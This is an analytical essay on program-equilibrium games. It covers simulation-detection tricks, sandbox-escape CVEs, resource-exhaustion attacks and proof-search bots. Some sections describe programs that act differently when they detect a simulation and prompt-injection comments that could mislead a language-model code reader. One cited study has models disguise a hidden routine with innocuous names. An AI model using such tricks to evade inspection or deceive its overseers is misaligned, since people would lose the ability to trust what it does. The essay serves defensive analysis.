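Mennen received 21 entries, which competed for a prize of half a bitcoin. Each played every other entry once, with 10 seconds per program. The three highest scorers all ignored their opponents' source code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points and defected about 80% of the time, while the second- and third-place entries defected half the time.

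Many of these points came from luck. Three entrants submitted programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28 despite behaving identically. A participant later ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which took a day, and published the average scores.

| Entry | What it did | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with unconditional cooperators; otherwise waited 9 seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
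| selbram | Simulated opponents and tested whether they reproduced their own source correctly | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, about 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated opponents and watched for changes in the size of their source | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
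| nshepperd | Simulated opponents, but crashed on those that used `eval` | 25 | 26.55 |
| Three unconditional cooperators | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | About 26.1 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searched the opponent's text for certain words | 20 | 24.24 |

Four of the top five programs in the rerun inspected their opponents, so the original result is poor evidence that reading source code is useless. But inspection produced little of the mutual cooperation it is supposed to make possible. The Selbram program was expected to meet many simulators and cooperate with them, but it defected against everyone in the original run.

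Other entrants' recognizers were often very weak. The entry that came last cooperated with any program that contained the word "quine", and also with any program that contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". A plain defector contains none of them. One participant examined every entry that had cooperated with selbram's program and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a program consisting of nothing but "return D". (One of the two was Sy's, which chose at random.)

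Entrants had also prepared for different opponents from the ones they faced. Several simulators started a timer in a parallel thread so that they could give up on a slow opponent and defect, and some included elaborate tricks against other simulators. But about a fifth of the entries turned out to be random and three more cooperated with everybody, and the best reply to both kinds is to defect.

Quinn's first place in the rerun doesn't show that waiting 9 seconds was a good idea, because stalling couldn't raise Quinn's own score. The wait could make a simulator run out of time, since two runs of Quinn's program take 18 seconds and the limit was 10. Quinn meant the delay only to take a point from rivals who would have defected anyway.

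Quinn may even have lost points because of the delay. HonoreDB's entry ran out of time against Quinn's program, but it cooperated with selbram's, which defected without waiting. If Quinn's program had answered at once, HonoreDB's entry might have cooperated with it too.

The delay could still have lowered each rival's score by up to 1 point, because each met Quinn's program once per tournament. That could have changed the ranking, since selbram finished only 0.93 behind. However, selbram's program returned D in every match of the original run, so it evidently didn't time out against Quinn's. The delay couldn't affect Sy's program, which ignored its opponents. Nobody ran Quinn's program without the wait, which would have shown whether the delay helped. The closest comparison is selbram's program, which defected without delay and did almost as well, so constant defection against a weak field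 probably explains most of Quinn's score.

### When the opponent can recognize a simulation

Quinn's program also used the clock to check whether it was being simulated. Quinn had heard that simulators might delete the waiting instructions from an opponent's code to save time, so the program timed its own wait. A wait that took no time would indicate a simulation. No entrant deleted the waits, so the test never succeeded.

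An opponent that can always tell a simulation from the match returns C in the simulation and D in the match, so it gets 5 and the simulator gets 0. Malicious software uses the same method when it looks for signs of an analyst's test machine and behaves harmlessly if it finds any.

Imperfect recognition can be enough. Let s be the probability that the opponent returns C in a simulation and m the probability that it returns C in the match. Against a simulator that copies one run, the opponent's expected payoff is

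3sm + (1 − m)(1 + 4s).

If the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real match, then s = m, and the formula becomes the random program's 1 + 3q − q², which reaches its maximum of 3 when the opponent always cooperates. If the opponent always returns C in simulations, then s = 1 and its payoff is 5 − 2m, which exceeds 3 whenever m is below 1. For example, an opponent that recognizes the real match one time in ten, defects then, and cooperates otherwise gets 3.2. To gain this advantage, it only needs a sign that sometimes appears in the match and never in a simulation.

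On a real computer, there are many possible ways for a program to detect that it is being simulated. When one program calls another, the computer records the unfinished call on a stack, so a simulated program starts deeper in the stack than a program in the match. A participant in 2013 pointed out that a program can measure its depth by calling functions until it exceeds the stack's limit and catching the error. A program might also check the clock, since a simulation starts later than the match does.

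BloodyShrimp's entry recorded the size of its opponent's source code and defected if the size changed. The size could change because programs on the ladder simulated their opponents with slightly altered copies of themselves, and these copies could differ in length from the originals. BloodyShrimp credited this test with many of the matches in which the entry defected against a cooperating opponent, though it also caused some mutual defections.

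A simulator can hide such signs by running the opponent in an interpreter with an artificial clock and a separate stack. But if the match uses the real clock and stack, the opponent can check for those instead. The organizer can solve this problem more easily by running every match in the same interpreter that simulators use and starting each run with the same clock reading and an empty stack.

### What randomization does and does not fix

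When a simulator ends the chain of simulations at random, the opponent can't tell from its input whether it is in a simulation or the actual match. εGroundedFairBot, for example, gives the opponent the same source code in both. Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to games with several players by having each program choose a random position in an imaginary repeated game.

Their program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, once for each k from 1 to T, with the first k numbers of the sequence removed. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Then T = 2, and the program simulates one round in which the sequence begins with 0.04 and another in which it begins with 0.35.

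A shortened random sequence looks like any other random sequence, so a simulated program can work out how many rounds come before its own but not whether any come after it. Similarly, players in a repeated game with a random ending don't know which round is the last.

The argument covers only what programs can learn from their inputs, which in this model are source code and random numbers. An implementation therefore has to keep programs from examining a clock or the stack. It also has to keep the random numbers secret until every player has submitted a program. If all programs receive the same sequence and a player knows how it begins, the player can write those numbers into a program, which will then recognize the match because only the match receives the full sequence. One participant in 2013 suggested seeding the random numbers with the hash of the first Bitcoin block after the deadline,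 which nobody could have known in advance.

A second limit remains even if no program can recognize a simulation. Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing.
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does.

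Private random numbers can make universal cooperation hard to enforce, even though the other two pirates can always hold a defector to 9 by hiring lawyers. Suppose each program has its own random numbers, and pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, using a number that stays the same in every round of one simulated history. The other pirates' programs simulate pirate 1 with different random numbers. Each simulation shows a defection with probability 3/4, independently of what pirate 1 does in the match and of what the other simulation shows. The other pirates therefore often punish pirate 1 when it cooperates and fail to punish it when it defects.

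Pirate 1 expects 10.75 gold pieces if both respond to a simulated defection by hiring a lawyer, and about 10.66 if both respond by defecting. No mixture of responses does better, so defecting is profitable and universal cooperation is not an equilibrium of these programs.

The same trick fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who defects with probability q in this way, and whose opponent copies what it sees, gets 3 − q − q², which is less than 3 whenever q > 0.

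Cooper and colleagues fix the pirates' problem with a random sequence that all programs share, so that a simulation and the match turn out the same way. A program might still avoid this by using private random numbers. If a simulated program reads any, the simulation returns a special symbol in place of its action, and the other programs can punish it. The test checks only whether the program reads private numbers, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide in general whether those numbers affect its answer.

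With shared randomness, these programs can enforce any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, simulation alone cannot achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. This is because a program can deviate only when its own chain of simulations is long, and other programs notice only if their chains are even longer.

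### When the sandbox itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the opponent's code stays inside the simulation. The sandbox meant to keep it there is itself software that reads hostile input. Two repaired flaws, one in Linux and one in a WebAssembly runtime, allowed code to pass a check and then do something the check was supposed to rule out, though neither involved a program game.

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system called eBPF. These programs run with the kernel's privileges, so a verifier first examines every path they could take. It tracks the range of values that each register (a small storage slot in the processor) could hold, without running the program on actual data, and rejects any program that might access memory outside its limits.

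CVE-2021-3490, a flaw Manfred Paul reported in 2021, was in this tracking. Registers hold 64 bits, and the verifier keeps one range for the whole register and another for its lower 32 bits. For three bitwise operations, the code for the lower half did nothing when the lower halves of both inputs were known exactly, because its author expected the 64-bit code to record the result. The 64-bit code did so only when both entire registers were known. When the lower halves were known but an upper half wasn't, neither recorded the result, and the lower half kept its old range.

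The verifier then worked from the wrong values for the register, while the processor used the real ones. An attacker could use the difference to get an out-of-bounds memory access approved and take control of the kernel. The fix was to make the 32-bit code record its own result. As in the Lean kernel bugs, one part of the code relied on a check that another part didn't always make.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format for running untrusted programs in browsers and on servers. Each program gets its own block of memory, which it addresses with 32-bit numbers. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, reserves about 6 gigabytes of address space for this block and the area around it, and makes the unused part inaccessible. Since no correctly compiled access can reach beyond the reserved space, the runtime can leave out most explicit bounds checks.

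In 2023 Wasmtime's developers disclosed a compiler flaw, CVE-2023-26489, that broke this assumption. WebAssembly calculates the address in 32 bits and discards any overflow. To save an instruction on common Intel and AMD processors, the compiler merged some multiplications into the memory access, where the processor did them in 64 bits and kept the overflow. For example, 2³⁰ × 8 is 2³³, which wraps around to 0 in 32 bits, but the compiled code used an address 8 gigabytes past the start of the block, outside the reserved space.

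A malicious program could therefore read or change memory up to about 34 gigabytes away, including other programs' memory. The developers removed the faulty translation rules and released patched versions.

Either flaw could let an opponent take over a simulator that relied on the sandbox. No limit on running time would prevent this, because one bad memory access takes almost no time. The same code could also behave differently in the flawed version of Wasmtime and in a correct one. If a simulator used one and the organizer used the other, the opponent could tell them apart without escaping the sandbox.

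### Ways to isolate the opponent

| Method | What contains the opponent's code | What it still shares with the simulator | Possible signs of a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The operating system | The kernel, the clock and usually some files | Timing, process details |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, which runs a separate operating system | The hardware | Timing, artificial devices |
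| Language without side effects | The interpreter | Nothing that the language can name | Only the input |

Running the opponent in a separate process is the easiest improvement on running it inside the simulator. It would have prevented the namespace problem, since each process has its own definitions. It also makes timers reliable, because the operating system can stop a whole process whatever its threads are doing. In 2013 Mennen first tried a timer in a thread beside the code it was timing, and it took about 18 seconds to stop an endless loop that should have ended after 10. Another participant warned that the entries would start so many timer threads of their own that they would crowd out the organizer's. Even in separate processes, both programs depend on the same kernel, so a flaw like the one in eBPF could break the separation.

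A virtual machine gives the opponent its own operating system, so a flaw in that system doesn't by itself expose the simulator. The opponent would also have to find a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware. The disadvantages are memory use and start-up time, which matter more when the opponent is also a simulator and has to start another virtual machine inside its own.

The third method prevents interference by using a language that has no instructions for changing shared data, opening files or reading the clock. If the interpreter is correct, the opponent can't do these things even when it runs in the simulator's own process. Several participants in the 2013 tournament wanted something like this for a second one. One suggested banning threads, timing and programs that change global variables. Another suggested a minimal language in which the organizer counts computation steps instead of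 seconds.

One participant asked whether the language should also guarantee that every program halts, by allowing only primitive recursion (roughly, loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start). Another objected that such a language couldn't simulate every program written in it. This objection applies only to simulations without a time limit. A loop with a fixed number of repetitions can run any program for that many steps, which is all a time-limited simulator needs.

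WebAssembly comes close to the third method, because a program can affect the outside world only through functions that its host supplies. This protection depends on the compiler, as the Wasmtime flaw showed. Running the interpreter in a separate process adds a second barrier.

Stronger isolation can make a simulation easier to recognize if the match itself runs without it. An opponent in a virtual machine might find artificial devices that the organizer's computer doesn't have. A restricted language avoids this problem when the organizer uses the same interpreter for the match. The opponent can then recognize a simulation only by its input, which randomization handles.

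### Language models as interpreters

A language model can read an opponent's code and predict what it will do without running it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call models used in this way "approximate interpreters". The opponent's code never runs on the reader's machine, so it can't alter a namespace, read the clock or exploit a flaw in a sandbox. But the model's prediction may be wrong.

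Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the strategies to check the answers. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct for 87.6% of the original programs. It was correct for 88.0% after the researchers removed comments and replaced the class names, and for 84.2% after they also replaced nearly all the other names with random strings. Models made significantly more mistakes on strategies that used randomness.

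These are good results for 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. But the programs in the library weren't written to deceive anybody. Even so, o4-mini, at 88% accuracy, misjudged about 29 of the 239, and an attacker needs only one defector that the model mistakes for a cooperator. An attacker with access to the same model can try different versions of a program until one works.

The question itself is also too weak for a recognizer. The correct answer for Quinn's program would be "yes" because it cooperates with unconditional cooperators, yet it defects against almost everyone else. A recognizer has to check how the opponent will treat the recognizer's own program.

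Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs for repeated games against each other, and instructed some to use deception. In one game, where players collect coins on a grid, one of these models planned to hide a routine that predicted its opponent's next move. The plan included harmless function names and a comment describing the routine as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". On average, though, the deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents.

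In these games, each model saw its opponent's program from the previous round, not the one the opponent was about to use, so it could read the old program perfectly and still be wrong about the new one.

An ordinary interpreter skips comments, but a language model reads them together with the code and may treat them as instructions. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, one model's program contained a comment addressed to the other player: "I am matching your cooperation. Please keep playing 0." The comment was harmless because both players got the same payoff and had no reason to mislead each other. Lin and colleagues justify exchanging source code directly in such settings, or when a player trains against copies of itself.

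In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector's author could add a comment to its code telling the reader to classify the program as a cooperator. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model is supposed to analyse. Neither paper measured how often this attack would succeed against a model reading an opponent's code.

Removing comments is an obvious precaution, and o4-mini's scores suggest that it reduces accuracy only a little on honest programs. As with a normalizer added to CliqueBot, the tool that removes them must use the same definition of a comment as the game's interpreter. Replacing names also helps, since an author can write a message as a function's name. Text in quotation marks is harder to deal with because the program may use it. In about 2% of the programs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obfuscated, traces of the strategy's original name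 survived in quoted text, and an attacker could put an instruction to the reader there too.

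## Opponents that use up time and memory

An opponent can defeat a recognizer without fooling it, by keeping it busy until it runs out of time or memory. Security researchers call this resource exhaustion. An endless loop keeps a simulator running forever if it has no time limit. Recognizers that never run the opponent's code can still take hours to process a short piece of text. CliqueBot is the exception, because it stops at the first character that differs from its own source.

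### Text that grows when a parser reads it

Many languages let authors name a piece of text and write the name in its place. If each definition uses the previous one twice, the text doubles every time, and 30 such definitions produce about a billion copies of the original. A well-known attack on XML, a format for structured documents, does this with ten repetitions per definition instead of two, expanding less than a kilobyte into about three gigabytes.

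A recognizer is open to this attack if it expands the opponent's program into a standard form, as one entrant's code analyser did in 2013. It can guard against the attack by counting characters during expansion and stopping at a limit. A limit on nesting alone is not enough. O'Connor's message language CBCL allows 64 levels of nesting, which would still give about 2 × 10¹⁹ copies if each level doubled the text, so the protection comes from its limit of 8,192 characters of expanded text.

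Compressed files cause similar trouble. Exported proofs can be very long, so players would want to compress them. The method behind ordinary zip files can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a one-megabyte attachment can unpack to a gigabyte, and an archive inside an archive multiplies the effect. The recognizer should count the bytes as they come out rather than rely on the size stated in the file's header, which the opponent's author also controls.

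A recognizer might also search the opponent's source with regular expressions, for instance to find comments. A finite automaton can do this in one pass, but many programming languages match regular expressions by backtracking, which means trying one way of dividing up the text and, if that fails, trying another. For example, a pattern might look for one or more groups of letters, each of any length, followed by a full stop. There are 2²⁹ (about 537 million) ways to divide a run of 30 letters into groups, and if no full stop follows, a backtracking matcher may try them all before giving up. The recognizer's author can fix this by rewriting the pattern or by using a matcher built on automata.

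### Data structures at their slowest

*Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes a class of such attacks. Programmers usually choose data structures for their average speed, and an attacker can choose input that triggers their worst-case running time.

A hash table, for example, stores each item in a slot that it computes from the item's content. Ordinary items spread over the slots, so the program finds any of them in a step or two. If an attacker picks items that all land in the same slot, the table turns into a list, which the program has to search from the beginning. Adding n items then takes about n²/2 comparisons, or five billion if an opponent's source contains 100,000 such names. *7.19. Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* gives sorting as another case, since an attacker can also slow the popular quicksort algorithm from roughly n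 log n steps to n².

Crosby and Wallach tried their attack on Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions. They sent it carefully chosen packets, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. After six minutes the server was using all its processor time and dropping as much as 71% of its traffic. Their remedy is universal hashing, which picks the hash function at random from a large family so the attacker can't work out which items will collide. They found it about as fast as ordinary hashing.

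Parsers store a program's names in hash tables, and proof kernels cache results in them, so hashing with a secret random key matters for recognizers too. In a program game, the opponent's author can read the recognizer, so a key written into its source code gives no protection. The recognizer has to draw the key when it runs, after both players have submitted their programs. The key affects only the recognizer's running time, so it doesn't change the answer unless time runs out.

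### Numbers and equality tests in a proof checker

A proof can include a number that would take far more memory to store than the proof itself. Writing 2 to the power of 2⁴⁰ takes about a dozen characters, but a kernel that stored the result in full would need 137 gigabytes.

Lean's release of 21 August 2026 included change #14849, which makes the kernel reject any natural number, or any calculation with one, that would take up more than 128 MB. This limit is still generous, since a number of that size has over 300 million decimal digits. The Lean Language Reference explains that the limit stops "pathological or adversarial inputs" from using unbounded time and memory. The few users with legitimate reasons to calculate with larger numbers can raise the limit with the `LEAN_NAT_MAX_SIZE` setting. Players in a program game would have to agree on this setting, because otherwise the recognizer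 could reject a proof that an honest opponent had tested under a higher limit.

The limit restricts the size of each number but not the time a calculation takes. The Ackermann function, for example, can be defined in three lines. Its value at (4, 2) is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, which fits into about 8 kilobytes. But a program that follows the definition reaches that value by adding 1 at a time, so it needs more steps than any computer could carry out. The program always halts, so a rule that admits only terminating programs would not exclude it.

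Equality tests can also take a long time even when they involve no large numbers. A checker often compares two expressions piece by piece and, if that fails, unfolds their definitions and compares them again. If both attempts lead to the same kind of choice at the next layer, the work doubles with each layer, and 30 layers require about a billion comparisons. A cache helps only when the same pairs come up repeatedly. The plain cache that Lean adopted in August to fix its equality bug draws fewer conclusions from past results than the old structure, so it probably gives up some speed for safety.

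DupocBot's budget, k, limits the length of a proof but not the time needed to check it. A 50-character candidate proof can make the checker compute both sides of an equation and compare them. If DupocBot reaches such a candidate early in its search, it may never reach a valid proof later on. Each candidate therefore needs its own time limit.

### The cost of searching for a proof

The number of candidates is a bigger problem. With an alphabet of 64 characters, every extra character of proof length multiplies the search by 64. A computer that checked a billion candidates a second would take about a second for strings of five characters, over a minute for six, more than an hour for seven and three days for eight. A computer a thousand times faster could add fewer than two characters to the length it searched in the same time. Oesterheld gives a million characters as an example of a length limit,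 and the number of strings of that length has 1.8 million digits.

DupocBot's search ends early only if it finds a proof. No proof exists if the opponent defects, so DupocBot tries every candidate. A program that consists of `return D` therefore takes up as much of its time as the most elaborate attack.

DupocBot could save time by also looking for a proof that its opponent defects, and stopping as soon as it finds one. But that might make two copies defect against each other, as two CupodBots do. The outcome a program tries to prove first matters, as Oesterheld explained to Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. DupocBot could instead run the opponent for a fraction of a second before it starts the search. This would catch the simplest defectors, but it would expose DupocBot to all the dangers of simulation.

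A practical search skips most candidates by considering only promising steps. If there are 10 promising steps at each point and the proof takes 12 steps, there are 10¹² paths. If the opponent's author adds enough plausible-looking definitions to raise the 10 to 20, the number of paths grows by a factor of 4,096. The author can do this without knowing anything about the proof. CertificateBot avoids the search altogether.

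### When simulations multiply

εGroundedFairBot has no trouble stopping when it plays its own copy, but some opponents can keep it from stopping. Let ε = 0.05, and suppose the opponent runs the bot m times before it answers. Each run of the bot returns C at once with probability 0.05. Otherwise the bot runs the opponent, which runs the bot m more times. So each run of the bot leads directly to 0.95m further runs on average. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and they use the same equations to work out whether a family line will die out.

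For m = 1, the expected total is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/0.05 = 20 runs.

Filan puts the number of rounds at (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 here, because he leaves out the first run.

For m = 2, each run leads to 1.9 more on average. The tenth generation has an expected 613 runs and the twentieth about 376,000, so the expected total is infinite. An infinite average doesn't by itself mean that the process never ends, so the chance of finishing needs a separate calculation:

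1. Let x be the probability that a run of the bot ever finishes.
2. The run finishes at once with probability 0.05. Otherwise both of the opponent's runs of the bot have to finish, which has probability x².
3. So x = 0.05 + 0.95x². The solutions are x = 1 and x = 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.
4. To see which is right, limit the depth. With no simulation at all, the bot finishes with probability 0.05. Allowing one level gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0524, and allowing two gives 0.0526. Further levels never push the figure above 0.05/0.95, so the smaller solution is the right one.

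The bot therefore finishes in about 5.3% of matches, nearly always because its first random draw made it cooperate.

Cooper and colleagues reach the same bound, ε/(1 − ε), for a version of Oesterheld's bot that simulates two opponents in a three-player game. They also prove that the chance of halting is below 1 whenever each bot runs more than one simulation on average. The same equation applies to the two-player game, where the opponent causes the extra simulation.

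Could a larger ε solve the problem? The table shows the results for other values.

| ε | Expected runs, m = 1 | Expected runs, m = 2 | Chance of finishing, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | Infinite | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 5 | Infinite | 25% |
| 1/3 | 3 | Infinite | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | Infinite | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 5 | 100% |

With a temptation payoff of 5, mutual cooperation between these bots is an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3. At ε = 1/3, the opponent still stalls the bot in half of all matches, and an opponent with m = 3 does even better.

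The opponent has the same difficulty. In its own match it also runs the bot twice, and the probability that both runs finish is 0.053², or less than 0.3%, so it needs a timer to give an answer. But the simulated opponent has that timer too. If it returns D after two seconds, the bot gets the D after about two seconds, copies it and finishes in time. To stall the bot, the opponent has to wait almost as long as the rules allow or exploit a slow simulation. If the bot's interpreter runs code ten times as slowly as the match does, and its artificial clock slows down with it, a wait of 1.1 seconds takes 11 seconds to simulate.

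Slow interpreters can even spoil a match between two copies of the bot. If each copy runs the other in its own interpreter, the interpreters become nested. A match reaches at least 13 levels slightly more than half the time, and if every level halves the speed, code on the thirteenth runs 8,192 times as slowly. The expected running time becomes infinite if each level makes code take more than about 5% longer to run. The designer can prevent this by giving the outermost interpreter a built-in instruction for running programs, so that all the simulations run side by side in one interpreter.

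### Cheaper ways to simulate

Cooper and colleagues' later bots take the depth of the simulation from a shared random sequence, so an opponent can run them twice, or ten times, and the match will still end with probability 1. This holds under certain conditions, chiefly that the opponent makes finitely many direct calls and passes on the shared sequence with no more than a fixed number of entries removed. An opponent can break these conditions by inventing a sequence in which every number is above ε, and the bot will then search forever for a number low enough to make it stop.

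These bots always halt against each other, but by default their expected running time is infinite for small ε. At ε = 0.05, the average depth is 19. In a two-player match of that depth, the programs run each other and themselves about 2.32 billion times in all. Nearly all of these runs repeat earlier ones with the same input. Cooper and colleagues therefore store and reuse each result, which leaves 38 different simulations and makes the expected time finite.

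Storing results doesn't help the original εGroundedFairBot in the same way, because each of its runs uses new random numbers. An opponent that runs it twice may need two independent samples, but a stored result would repeat the first.

Oesterheld suggested another saving when Filan remarked that the programs' repeated calls to each other seemed wasteful. A clever compiler could recognize that both programs are εGroundedFairBots. It could then draw the depth at random without making any of the calls, or determine that the answer is C at any depth. Filan pointed out that proof search already has this advantage, since the effort of proving that two copies cooperate doesn't grow as ε gets smaller. But the compiler's shortcut works only for programs it recognizes, so it reintroduces some of the problems of text comparison.

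### Who gains from stalling

In a single game, an attacker usually scores less by stalling than by cooperating honestly. Cooperation would have earned 3 points, but a defector that stalls gets only 1, whether the inspecting program then defects or, under the 2013 rules, gives no answer.

Theorists have mostly set aside the question of what happens when programs never halt. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined in that case, and in a 2022 note Oesterheld assumes that programs either halt or get a default action such as D. For some of their results, Cooper and colleagues also exclude programs that loop forever when they detect another program choosing the wrong action. If an unfinished match gave both players nothing, a program could threaten its opponent with such a loop, which would be a harsher punishment than defection.

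An attacker gains directly from stalling when the inspecting program fails open, meaning it cooperates if inspection ends without an answer. The attacker then gets 5. CupodBot fails open by design, because it cooperates unless it finds a short enough proof that the opponent defects. A defector only has to make that proof too long. The defector can do this by running a long calculation that has no known shortcut and returning D only if the result matches a value its author worked out beforehand. To prove that the program defects, CupodBot has to verify the whole calculation. A simple counting loop would not work, because a proof can cover it in a line or two.

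A player may also stall because rank matters more than score, as with the 2013 program that waited nine seconds before defecting. The motive is stronger in tournaments that disqualify slow programs. Filan describes one such tournament on the prediction market Manifold, where entrants wrote short JavaScript programs. He recalls that simple checks of the opponent's text were better than nothing for people who couldn't fit in anything cleverer.

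*The Darwin Game* (2020), a LessWrong tournament based on a repeated bargaining game, had harsher rules. The organizer, lsusr, would remove every copy of a program that used too much computing time and restart the tournament without it. An opponent could therefore eliminate a simulator by stalling it once. An entrant called Multicore worried about such "landmines" and simulated only opponents with at most two opening parentheses in their source. Every entry needed two to define its required functions, so an opponent that met this limit had none left for calling anything dangerous. Multicore also considered planting a landmine, but decided that other simulators would be as careful or that someone else would eliminate them anyway.

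One participant suggested that a program could use the rule to signal its allies by getting itself disqualified on purpose. Its absence after the restart would give them information about the other entries. Another replied that this wouldn't work, because each program could identify only its current opponent.

Finally, an attacker may want to disable the inspector for the benefit of others. While Bro was dropping 71% of its traffic, an accomplice's packets would have had a good chance of getting through uninspected. An agent that inspects many opponents from one shared allotment of computing time has the same weakness. If it sets aside a minute per hour and allows each opponent ten seconds, six stalling opponents use up the hour's supply. If the agent fails open, the next opponent can then defect and collect 5. If it fails closed, defecting when it has no answer, it turns away honest opponents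 for the rest of the hour and loses 2 points on each.

Attackers can also make inspection take so much time and memory that it isn't worth doing. Suppose a share h of opponents are honest conditional cooperators, the rest defect, and each inspection uses time and memory worth c points on average. An agent that inspects accurately averages 1 + 2h − c points, while one that always defects gets 1, so inspection is worthwhile only if c < 2h. When half of all opponents are honest, attackers who raise c above 1 give the agent a reason to stop cooperating with anybody.

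### What an attack costs each side

The attacker does the hard work once, and the resulting text works against every recognizer that runs the same code, using up the defender's time and memory in every match.

Whether the attacker's own program slows down depends on where the slow-to-process material is. A proof attached to the program doesn't slow it during the match, because the game never reads the proof, so the program can answer at once while the recognizer is still checking. Colliding names in the source code are less convenient for the attacker, because the game's interpreter also has to read them and may slow down too.

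The attacker and its target are most evenly matched when the target simulates its opponent. One simulation takes about as much time and memory as the opponent uses in its own match, so the attacker needs something that multiplies what the simulator uses, such as a slow interpreter or a simulator that runs its opponent more than once.

### Honest opponents that take too long

A recognizer can run out of time even when its opponent isn't hostile. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* illustrates this with BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies the answer, but defects if none arrives. Neither BudgetBot nor εGroundedFairBot is hostile, yet the two can easily fail to cooperate. Suppose that each run of εGroundedFairBot takes a tenth of a second and that ε = 0.05. The chain of simulations is longer than ten runs with probability 0.95¹⁰, so BudgetBot defects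 in about 60% of matches. With ε = 0.2 this falls to about 11%, but εGroundedFairBot then also cooperates with a plain defector 20% of the time.

The post also describes a recognizer that avoids nested simulation. It edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing every call that checks how the recognizer will treat the opponent with the answer C, and then analyses whether the edited program can still defect. This is quick and gives the right result for εGroundedFairBot and BudgetBot, since both cooperate when they predict cooperation. But BudgetBot still has to inspect the recognizer, and if that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects while the recognizer cooperates. The recognizer and its own copy also defect against each other, because the copy contains no calls that the recognizer can replace.

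Running time alone doesn't distinguish these cases from deliberate exhaustion. A long calculation that has no effect on the answer is only weak evidence of an attack, because machine-generated code is often full of them, and Rice's theorem rules out a general test for them. The author's incentives are more informative. An honest author wants the inspection to succeed, so if the recognizer's limits are public, the author can measure in advance how much time and memory the inspection takes, and simplify the program or attach a proof. An author who means to defect can't attach a proof of cooperation that the checker will accept, unless the checker has a bug.

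## What to do when inspection runs out of budget

Any budget is too small for some opponents, so a program's author has to decide in advance whether the program should fail closed, defecting when it has no answer, or fail open, cooperating instead. (Security engineers use the same terms for equipment. A lock that opens during a power cut fails open.) DupocBot fails closed. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", fails open:

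```
def CupodBot(k, opponent_source):
    claim = "the opponent defects against CupodBot(k)"
    for s in all strings of at most k characters:
        if proof_checker(opponent_source, s, claim):
            return D
    return C
```

Critch and colleagues match CupodBot with a program that always defects. With k = 10, no proof fits, so CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. With k = 1 billion, or about 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily and CupodBot defects. The table gives the payoffs for this and similar matches, with the first program's payoff first.

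| Match | Budget too small for any proof | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot against its copy | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| DupocBot against a program that always cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| DupocBot against a program that always defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CupodBot against its copy | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| CupodBot against a program that always cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| CupodBot against a program that always defects | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

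With a tiny budget, a program can't prove anything about its opponent, so it plays its default move in every match. Two CupodBots therefore cooperate, but any defector can exploit them.

If the proof checker is sound, CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect. This guarantee protects the opponent, whereas DupocBot's guarantee protects its owner.

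Some programs never use their generous default. Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, which cooperates unless it can prove the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves that statement. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, and DIMCID finds it.

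### A defector that CupodBot can't catch

Contrarian, the program that does the opposite of what a recognizer predicts, did DupocBot no harm. Built around CupodBot's recognizer, it becomes a successful attack:

```
def Contrarian(k, opponent_source):
    claim = "Contrarian(k) defects against opponent_source"
    if some proof of claim has at most k characters:
        return C
    return D
```

1. Suppose the claim had a proof of at most k characters. Contrarian would find it and cooperate, which would make the claim false. A sound system can't prove a false claim, so there is no such proof.
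2. Contrarian's search therefore fails, and it defects.
3. CupodBot looks for a proof of the same claim with the same limit. It finds none, cooperates and gets 0, while Contrarian gets 5.

Duclaux and colleagues use a similar program, AntiBot, to show that proving a search has failed can take more characters than the search allowed.

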